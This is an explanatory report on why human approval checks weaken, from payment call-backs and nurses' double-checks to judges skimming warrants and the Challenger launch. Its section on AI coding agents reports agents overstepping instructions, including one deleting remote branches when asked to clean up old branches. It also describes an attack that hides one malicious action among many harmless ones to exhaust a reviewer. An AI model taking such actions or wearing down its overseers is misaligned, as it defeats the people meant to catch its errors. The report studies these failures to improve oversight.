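Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of call-back verification in companies. Banks and the police learn about fraudulent payments that went through, but a clerk who calls a supplier, discovers a fraud and cancels the payment may never report the attempt. The case for call-backs therefore rests mainly on how they work and on frauds like Arup's that a single call would have exposed.

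Rank and Jacobson's 16 nurses offer some indirect support, since all of those who refused the order had tried to check it. But checking was voluntary, and the nurses who did it may already have been the most doubtful. A mandatory call-back would matter most for nurses with no doubts, like those in Hofling's study who never noticed the overdose.

Any safeguard is less effective when staff skip it. If a call-back exposes 98% of the fraudulent requests it is used on, but staff make the call for only 70% of them, it stops about 69% of fraudulent requests.

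At a help desk, the agent would hang up and call the employee on the number already in the company's records. If the employee has lost that phone, the agent needs another way to verify them, such as calling their manager, also on a number from the records. J.P. Morgan's warning against updating contact details because of an inbound call applies here too, since the Clorox hacker asked for such a change.

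A company can find out how often its staff make the call-back by copying Hofling's method. Testers telephone the help desk posing as locked-out employees, and the company counts how many get a reset without a call-back. Asking the agents what they would do is easier but much less reliable. Hofling's team described the Astroten order to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse it. Most of them were students, and none had an impatient doctor on the line, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between what nurses say and what they do by an unknown amount. Still, a manager who relied on their answers would have wrongly expected the ban on telephone orders to hold.

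## Approval fatigue from repeated prompts

A reviewer who approves her fortieth request of the day may sincerely believe that she checked it, unlike a help-desk agent who knowingly waives a check. Approval fatigue makes reviewers miss more bad requests, but the records still show a proper approval for every request, so an auditor who only counts signatures will find nothing wrong.

At least three separate effects can make reviewers less attentive. People respond less to a prompt they have seen many times, overlook rare dangers, and dismiss messages that interrupt other work. Redesigning a prompt may help with the first effect, but fraud will still be rare and reviewers will still be busy.

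### Habituation to a familiar prompt

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it in 102 students who installed apps on their own Android phones over three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. A quiz confirmed that the students knew which permissions to reject.

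At first the students rejected 87% of the apps they were supposed to reject. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance still rejected 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and over a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so neither a heavy workload nor the rarity of danger explains the decline. The students may have learned that installing a forbidden app had no bad consequences. But both groups had the same chance to learn that, so the 21-point gap between them probably comes from differences in how the warnings looked.

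In a separate five-day experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings fell with repetition and recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who grow used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, though the effect is weaker when the warnings look or work differently from the notifications. A reviewer may therefore pay little attention to an approval prompt even the first time she sees it, if it resembles the notifications she dismisses every day.

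### Why reviewers miss rare dangers

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how often people miss rare targets in a laboratory task similar to airport baggage screening. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) reports that people in that study missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After a long run of images with no target, people decide more quickly that the next one has none either.

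Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many people noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. They ran a similar task with 20 participants and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, the participants with this key missed 10% of targets and the others missed 31%. A short delay before an approval takes effect might similarly let reviewers reverse their mistakes, though only those they notice themselves.

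Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity had the same effect on radiologists, who spend much longer on each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the regular workload of 14 breast radiologists. About 1% of the scans in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers.

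Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session where half the scans showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in its ordinary work. The radiologists knew the second session was a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But they had more reason to be careful in their ordinary work, when they thought every scan belonged to a current patient.

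Harmful requests may be much rarer than one in a hundred. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These figures may not apply to a finance department, because reading a payment request differs from searching an X-ray image. If they do, even roughly, a company that blocks more fraud before review will make its reviewers worse at spotting the fraud that still reaches them.

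### Prompts that interrupt other work

People can also ignore a prompt because it arrives at a bad moment. Jenkins et al. (2016), in *How Messages That Interrupt Can Make Us Vulnerable*, paid 856 people to watch and summarise an online video. At one of nine moments, a message from the Chrome browser offered to remove unwanted software from their computer. Among those who saw it while waiting for a page to load, 22% ignored it, compared with 87% of those who saw it while copying the code they needed to get paid. Each person saw the message at only one of these moments, so repetition during the study cannot account for the difference.

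Doctors' software repeatedly interrupts them with warnings about drug interactions and allergies and reminders of overdue vaccines and tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many overrides are medically correct, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often clinicians catch real problems.

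Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 330,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

If extra reminders caused this decline, adding one could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when she gets three per visit, or 0.6 in total. With four, she would accept 14%, or 0.56. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who got more reminders may also have had sicker patients and less time for each reminder.

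Acceptance did not depend on how many patients a clinician saw. It also did not steadily decline after a new reminder was introduced, which seems to conflict with the phone experiment. But only six new reminders were suitable for this test, and the clinicians typically received more than 5,000 alerts and reminders a year. They may already have been so used to the format that a new reminder seemed familiar.

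The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, generally to do something else. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment.

### Flooding a user with login prompts

An attacker can wear down a reviewer on purpose. In many companies, an employee who enters her password gets a prompt on her phone and taps a button to approve the login. An attacker who has stolen her password can keep triggering this prompt by trying to log in.

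This happened to an Uber contractor in September 2022. Uber said the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's device. The login prompts blocked the attacker at first, but he kept trying, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and internal tools, including the company's Slack. He told outsiders that he had also messaged the contractor while posing as Uber's IT staff.

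Even a careful user is vulnerable to enough attempts. If she has a 2% chance of approving each prompt, and each decision is independent, the chance that she approves at least one of 50 is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With 100 prompts, the chance of at least one approval rises to 87%. The real risk may be higher, because every refusal brings another prompt and a single approval makes them stop. This gives people a strong incentive to approve one, especially at two in the morning.

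The usual remedy is number matching, in which the login screen displays a short number that the user has to type into the app on her phone. In an attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user cannot approve his login by tapping a button out of habit or annoyance. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for login prompts in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

The attacker can still ring the user, claim to be from the IT department and read the number out to her. But that requires a conversation, and she may recognise the trick, whereas a flood of prompts needs only a program that keeps trying to log in. Capping login attempts also helps, because it limits how many prompts the attacker can send.

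### One dangerous command among routine ones

AI coding agents give programmers a similar stream of prompts. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode it asks permission before running a command, since a bad command could delete files or publish a company's secrets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people check these requests.

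A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

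143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, an AI system that decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

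Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise as dangerous, which limited how much the human check added.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

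Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the failure. If all 1,053 testers had kept up the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. The extra 36 are 4% of the 910 they missed. Some testers may have been tired of permission prompts before the study began, or may not have recognised the danger. Their own code was also not at risk in the test environment, which could have made them more careless than they would be at work.

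The students in the phone experiment started at 87%. They had a list of four things to refuse, had passed a quiz on it, and saw a forbidden item in more than a third of warnings. The testers had no list, and the vendor planted one dangerous command per session. The two tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but a reviewer who knows exactly what to refuse probably starts with a large advantage.

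When reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful requests, tightening the exception path barely reduces the share that pass. With no exceptions, 86.4% would pass. If a fifth of all harmful requests went through an exception path where 90% succeed, that share would rise only to 87.1%.

In actual use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported. Neither figure proves that people approve without reading, because if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was known in advance.

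Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since the experiment supported its decision to make the classifier the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic had earlier reported that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 11% in the experiment.

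Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. The experiment found a difference in the same direction, but users in the real sessions chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

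Software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the study, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it protects the agent against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

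### When more review makes a system less safe

If every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending her a harmless one makes her slightly worse at judging the others. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose reliability, or catch rate, depends on how many requests she has already handled:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

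The load is the number of requests so far, and the capacity is the number she can review before tiring. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous request among the first 25. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 0.2 at a load of 65, where it stays. At a load of 50, her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so she misses half of the dangerous requests.

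Suppose 100 requests arrive in a day, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. An automatic filter sends the riskiest-looking requests to the reviewer and approves the rest. The second column gives the filter's accuracy, which is invented, and the last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Requests sent to reviewer | Share of dangerous requests this includes | Reviewer's average reliability | Dangerous requests that pass |
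|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 40 | 90% | 94% | 15% |
| 70 | 97% | 71% | 31% |
| 100 | 100% | 56% | 44% |

When the reviewer gets only 15 requests, she makes no mistakes, but the filter has already approved half of the dangerous ones. When she gets all 100, the filter approves nothing, but she is too tired to catch many of the dangerous requests that come later. She catches the largest number of dangerous requests when she gets 40, even though the filter approves one in ten of them without showing it to her.

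The formula also shows when an extra request is worth sending to her. Suppose three dangerous requests will arrive later, while her reliability is falling. If an extra request early in the day lowers her chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, she will catch 0.06 fewer on average. The extra request is then worth sending only if it has more than a 6% chance of being dangerous.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, deliberately chosen to include many hard cases, with an AI model helping to score their risk. With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent her 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the failure rate fell to 39% for sending everything and 22% for the best policy, which still didn't send her every action.

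Turan says the central result of this simulation follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. If a reviewer's reliability stayed constant, sending her more requests could never reduce the number of dangerous ones she catches. Turan did not base the rate of decline on an experiment, and the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is clearly unrealistic.

The testers' results suggest how much this optimism matters. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests among her first 50 and 5% after that. In the example above, 85% of the dangerous requests would get through if she were sent 40 requests, and 89% if she were sent all 100. The difference is small because she catches so little even when fresh. A company with such reviewers would gain far more by changing how they review requests than by changing how many they get.

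Turan also simulated an attacker who tires the reviewer with harmless actions and hides one malicious action among them. Under a cautious policy that sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. Under a policy that sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 to have any chance. The more cautious policy was easier to exploit because it let the attacker use up the reviewer's attention faster.

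### Fewer prompts and reviews of whole plans

The obvious first step is to remove prompts that give the reviewer no new information. About a quarter of the reminders in the New York study repeated an earlier one for the same clinician and patient within a year. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they also overrode 88% of the repeats. Software could stop repeating a reminder after a clinician overrides it, unless the patient's condition changes.

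But removing useless prompts may not restore much attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The organisation also needs a good way to decide which prompts are useless, since the example above depends on a filter that rarely approves anything dangerous. If prompts remain too frequent, users will look for ways to switch them off.

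Asking people to approve a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, which interrupts users less than prompts during the work and shows them the purpose of steps that are hard to judge separately. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

The 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because Anthropic's experiment planted none in the plans, and users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design. A reasonable plan can also include an unreasonable command. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project), and the agent tried to delete copies on a remote server. A user who had approved a plan with that wording would not have known about the deletion. Any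 irreversible command that the plan does not specify therefore still needs a separate check.

### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners during normal work. Threat image projection software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take remedial training.

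Planted cases may also improve detection directly, by making targets seem less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026) asked students to find particular letters among similar shapes, and added images with a known target and immediate feedback. In one experiment with 32 participants, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

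The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In another of their experiments, participants looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, participants got better at finding that letter but not the other. A finance department that plants only fake invoices may therefore do nothing to help its staff notice a fraudulent change of bank details, and thieves will prefer the kinds of fraud it doesn't test for.

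Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, and the only one that worked was giving searchers bursts of frequent targets with feedback, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The bursts also raised false alarms, which in an approval system would mean rejecting more honest requests.

Even if planted cases don't make reviewers better, they measure the share of bad cases that reviewers catch, which ordinary approval records cannot do. For this reason, Evans and colleagues suggested using their method to audit radiologists. A company could do the same by adding fake payment requests to a reviewer's queue, provided its software cancels any that the reviewer approves.

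Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many tests. If she catches 15 of 20 planted requests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Pooling results across a department gives a precise average much sooner, but it can hide one reviewer who approves everything.

Planting cases also takes money and time that could go to other safeguards, such as having two people read each scan (double screening). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve cancer detection over double screening.

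## Second reviews that add little checking

A second reader of a scan helps only if she examines it herself. Rubber-stamping means approving a request without examining it, and even people with years of training and a duty to examine every case do it. Habituation to repeated prompts is one cause, but an alert reviewer may also rubber-stamp because she trusts the requester, expects another checker to catch any mistake, has too little time, or knows she will face no consequences for a wrong approval.

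### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose two people review every payment, and each catches 80% of the harmful ones. If they work independently, the first misses 20% and the second misses 20% of those, so 4% get through.

Now suppose the second reviewer examines only some of the payments and otherwise copies the first reviewer's approval. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the two catch rates, and let *q* be the share of payments that the second reviewer really examines. The share of harmful payments that pass both reviewers is

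(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *q*·*d*₂)

If the first reviewer misses 20% of faulty payments and the second catches 80% of the missed ones she examines, the result depends on how many she examines. If she examines a quarter of them, 0.2 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 16% of faulty payments get through. Every payment still carries two signatures, but the second reviewer catches only a fifth of what the first one missed.

The first reviewer may also relax because she knows a colleague will check the payment after her. If her catch rate falls to 70%, 24% of harmful payments get through, which is more than a single careful reviewer would miss.

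| Arrangement | First reviewer catches | Second reviewer examines | Harmful payments that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 80% | – | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers | 80% | 100% | 4% |
| Second mostly copies | 80% | 25% | 16% |
| Second mostly copies, first relaxes | 70% | 25% | 24% |

If the second reviewer examines only a quarter of the payments and the first reviewer's catch rate drops below 75%, the company is worse off than it would be with one careful reviewer.

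Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same things. Suppose half of the harmful payments are crude enough for anyone to catch, and the other half are good forgeries that each reviewer catches 60% of the time. Each reviewer then catches 80% of harmful payments. Together they miss 16% of the good forgeries, which is 8% of all harmful payments and twice the 4% they would miss if their errors were fully independent.

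### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Children's hospitals commonly require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. In an independent check, each nurse compares the drug, the dose and the patient with the prescription without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether 4 ml looks right.

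In a 2020 study by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

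| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An audit of completed double-checks would have shown about 94% compliance, but where policy required double-checking, it had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. Nurses made only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether those work. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

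Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd gives her colleague a reason to check it carefully. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in general, so the second check may not account for the whole difference.

The randomised trial *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) compared the two methods in 41 two-hour simulations. Pairs of nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes using single checks and sometimes independent double-checks. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double-checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, double-checks would have caught about 89% (1 − 0.337²).

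The gain came entirely from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double-checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double-checks, a difference that chance could explain.

The trial also found social loafing, a drop in individual effort when people work in pairs. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first in a pair. If that ratio applies to the 73.0% they caught alone, they caught about 58% as first checkers. That would be a larger drop than from 80% to 70% in the payment example.

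Older research rarely separated independent checks from primed ones. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking works better than single-checking. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they had distinguished the two kinds of check.

The reasons nurses give for inadequate double-checks are also common in other workplaces. *Double checking medicines*, a study of 991 error reports and 40 interviews at a hospital in northern England, lists deference to authority among the main problems. A junior nurse who has heard a senior colleague's answer must contradict that colleague to report a mistake. The study also found that when a double-check missed an error, the hospital did not appear to investigate the check. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*,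 a review of the barriers, nurses also face interruptions and heavy workloads, often cannot find a second nurse, and may see little need for the check.

A hospital could spend the same hours on fewer checks and make each one independent, with the second nurse working out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. The 2026 trial supports this for experienced nurses. For less experienced nurses, its recommendation to strengthen single checks looks more promising, since having a second checker seems to make these nurses less careful.

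### Judges who approve search warrants

To get a search warrant, an American police officer submits an affidavit (a sworn statement of facts), and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime. The suspect normally doesn't know about the application, so nobody argues against it, and the judge is the only independent check before the search.

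De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges in Utah between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's electronic system recorded, to the second, when a judge first opened each application and when the judge decided. The time between the two is the most the judge could have spent reading, because it also includes any interruptions and time spent preparing the warrant.

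Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, leaving aside those that officers withdrew. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Simple cases don't explain the speed, because excluding drink-driving cases, which mostly follow a standard form, raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds.

The median affidavit had 979 words. An average adult would need about four minutes to read that, or a minute and a half if skimming at 650 words a minute. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

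Judges also spent little extra time on longer affidavits. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, so length accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in time. De Figueiredo told UConn Today that this suggests "a perfunctory reading" (*UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*).

Despite the weak correlation, judges apparently did read more when there was more to read, though at close to skimming speed. After the researchers accounted for the type of case, the district and the judge's background, every extra 600 words went with about one extra minute, a statistically significant link. Even a real effect of length would explain little of the variation in approval times, which ranged from one second to 43 hours.

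### Whether good applications explain the approvals

As with permission prompts, a high approval rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping. Officers learn what judges expect and gain nothing from an application that fails. Probable cause is also a fairly low bar. In a 2016 survey, 124 judges equated it, on average, with about 50% certainty. Maximo Langer reviewed the Utah study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He finds its concerns persuasive but notes that there is no baseline for how many applications careful judges would approve or how long their reviews would take.

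Good preparation does less to explain the differences between judges. Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Judges take turns on duty, so over time they should see applications of similar quality. Officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge's shift began. If they did this mainly with weak applications, the lenient judges saw more of them, and the real gap in standards is wider than the gap in approval rates. Still, the gap doesn't show which judges were wrong, since the strict ones may have demanded too much.

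De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with little or no basis for probable cause. In one, police who had found a stolen gun under a car seat asked for DNA samples from two people without explaining what the DNA would help to prove.

The researchers also read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of facts, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it, about 15 times the average adult's speed. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve an application in which the officer had apparently filled in the wrong boxes. The resulting warrant allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a cracked screen protector, without identifying the phone's owner or location.

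Good preparation can explain why a judge quickly approves a sound application, but not why a judge approves one with an obvious defect. The mistake about the phone was probably harmless, though, and the researchers did not count how many of the 231 warrants the judges should have refused. Their reading therefore shows that judges miss some bad applications, but not what share they miss.

Judges spent a median of nearly seven minutes on a denial, more than twice as long as on an approval. In principle a denial could be faster, because a single missing element is enough to reject an application. The extra time suggests that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong, though part of it may be spent writing down a reason.

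### Why a judge has little reason to refuse

A judge sees the same officers repeatedly and may come to trust them or want to avoid friction. During a week on duty, the judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, often late at night. Refusing an application creates more work because most officers revise and resubmit it.

A wrong approval, by contrast, rarely has consequences for the judge. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no system for telling judges whether the searches they approved had turned up anything. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but in an older study of 7,500 cases in three states, courts excluded physical evidence in only 0.69% of cases.

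Judges at different stages can also rely on each other. In a survey from the 1970s, some judges reasoned that magistrates should generally issue the warrant because the police know the facts best and a trial judge will consider the case later. But a trial court may admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. The first judge's approval can therefore weaken the later check that judge was counting on.

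A minimum review time would do little, since a judge could wait out the time without reading the application. De Figueiredo and colleagues prefer random audits of past decisions and more feedback to judges about their own habits, including how long they take. Knowing that a colleague approved a warrant primes an auditor to agree, so audits would probably work better if the auditor decided first and saw the original decision afterwards.

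### Human sign-off on automated recommendations

Software can prime a reviewer much as a colleague can. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A person who sees the system's answer before forming her own view is more likely to agree with it.

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system sped up payment for routine care. Patients sued the company in July 2023.

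Since 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision that denies care as medically unnecessary. To make a difference, the rule has to make the doctor look at the patient's case, because requiring only a signature would not have changed much at Cigna, where doctors already signed the rejections.

Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the person who signs off. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using the algorithm. In this report's terms, the agency would have to measure its reviewers'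 catch rate.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise the law as requiring that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, notice anomalies, guard against automation bias and override the system. But they argue that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision.

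The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second officer who can see that a colleague has confirmed the match may copy the answer.

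The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as facial identification.

### How oversight can wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A programmer who writes code every day knows the program well enough to notice when a change looks odd. Once an agent writes the code, she gets less practice and knows the program less well, so she is less able to judge the agent's changes. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in industry, where the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times she has to take over.

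Reviewers' habits could also affect the AI. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the AI on them, a reviewer who approves any confident summary teaches it to write confident summaries. These are easier to approve without checking, so the next round of training data may be worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible but report no experiment that demonstrates it. Some of their evidence for lost skills is preliminary or self-reported by users.

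Their most direct remedy for copying is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the system's recommendation. In the payment example, the second reviewer would then really examine all the payments sent to her instead of 25% of them, and the share of harmful payments that pass would fall from 16% to 4% if her mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's. This would take much more of her time, so a company might reserve it for large or irreversible actions. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

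Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers practice regularly without AI and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. Employers could monitor whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or complex requests take no longer than simple ones. This takes less work than planting test cases, but it shows only how long a reviewer took, not whether she was right. It also becomes less reliable once she knows about it, because she can leave a request open while she does something else.

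## How skipped steps become normal practice

A judge who skims an affidavit knows she is supposed to read it, but a group can stop noticing that it has shortened a check. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

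### Challenger's O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it. The launch day was unusually cold, the rings sealed badly, and a joint failed.

After working with an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, Vaughan concluded in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the Challenger launch was a mistake and that nobody had broken a rule. Vaughan had expected to find malpractice, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In the familiar account, given for example in the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, managers overruled worried engineers to keep to the schedule.

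The engineers had originally predicted no damage to the O-rings. When a returning booster showed some, they treated it as an increased risk, looked for a cause, which could be as small as a piece of lint on a ring, and fixed it. They then judged the risk acceptable, and the clean flights that followed seemed to confirm their judgement. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original prediction, and tolerated a little more.

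O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, explains why this record looked less alarming at the time. The worst damage until then occurred on a launch in January 1985, after three nights of about 20°F (−7°C). Engineers suspected that the cold had caused it, but they had no data to prove this and thought such weather was unlikely to return.

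From mid-1985, rings eroded on every flight. The engineers had predicted this because they had just introduced a procedure that positioned the rings better but made erosion more likely. Each new case therefore seemed to show that they understood the joint.

They also believed that the secondary ring would hold if the primary one failed. But NASA itself had classed the O-rings since December 1982 as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. After one flight in 1985, engineers found that a secondary ring had eroded too, which meant that the primary had failed. NASA responded that July with a launch constraint, which formally bars flights until someone resolves the problem or waives the constraint. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2014) quotes the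 commission's finding that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed these constraints and then regularly waived them.

Vaughan argues that the actions the Rogers Commission treated as violations followed NASA's rules. The engineers who opposed the last launch had recommended flying after earlier damage. The commission judged NASA more harshly, finding that it had played down the problems with the joint in management briefings. But even if Vaughan is right about the rules, a properly authorised waiver still departs from the standard it waives. An auditor comparing the paperwork with the rules could have found every signature in place while the reviewers approved flights they would once have stopped. In terms of the earlier formula, the catch rate was falling, so the safeguard could weaken even if the exception rate stayed the same.

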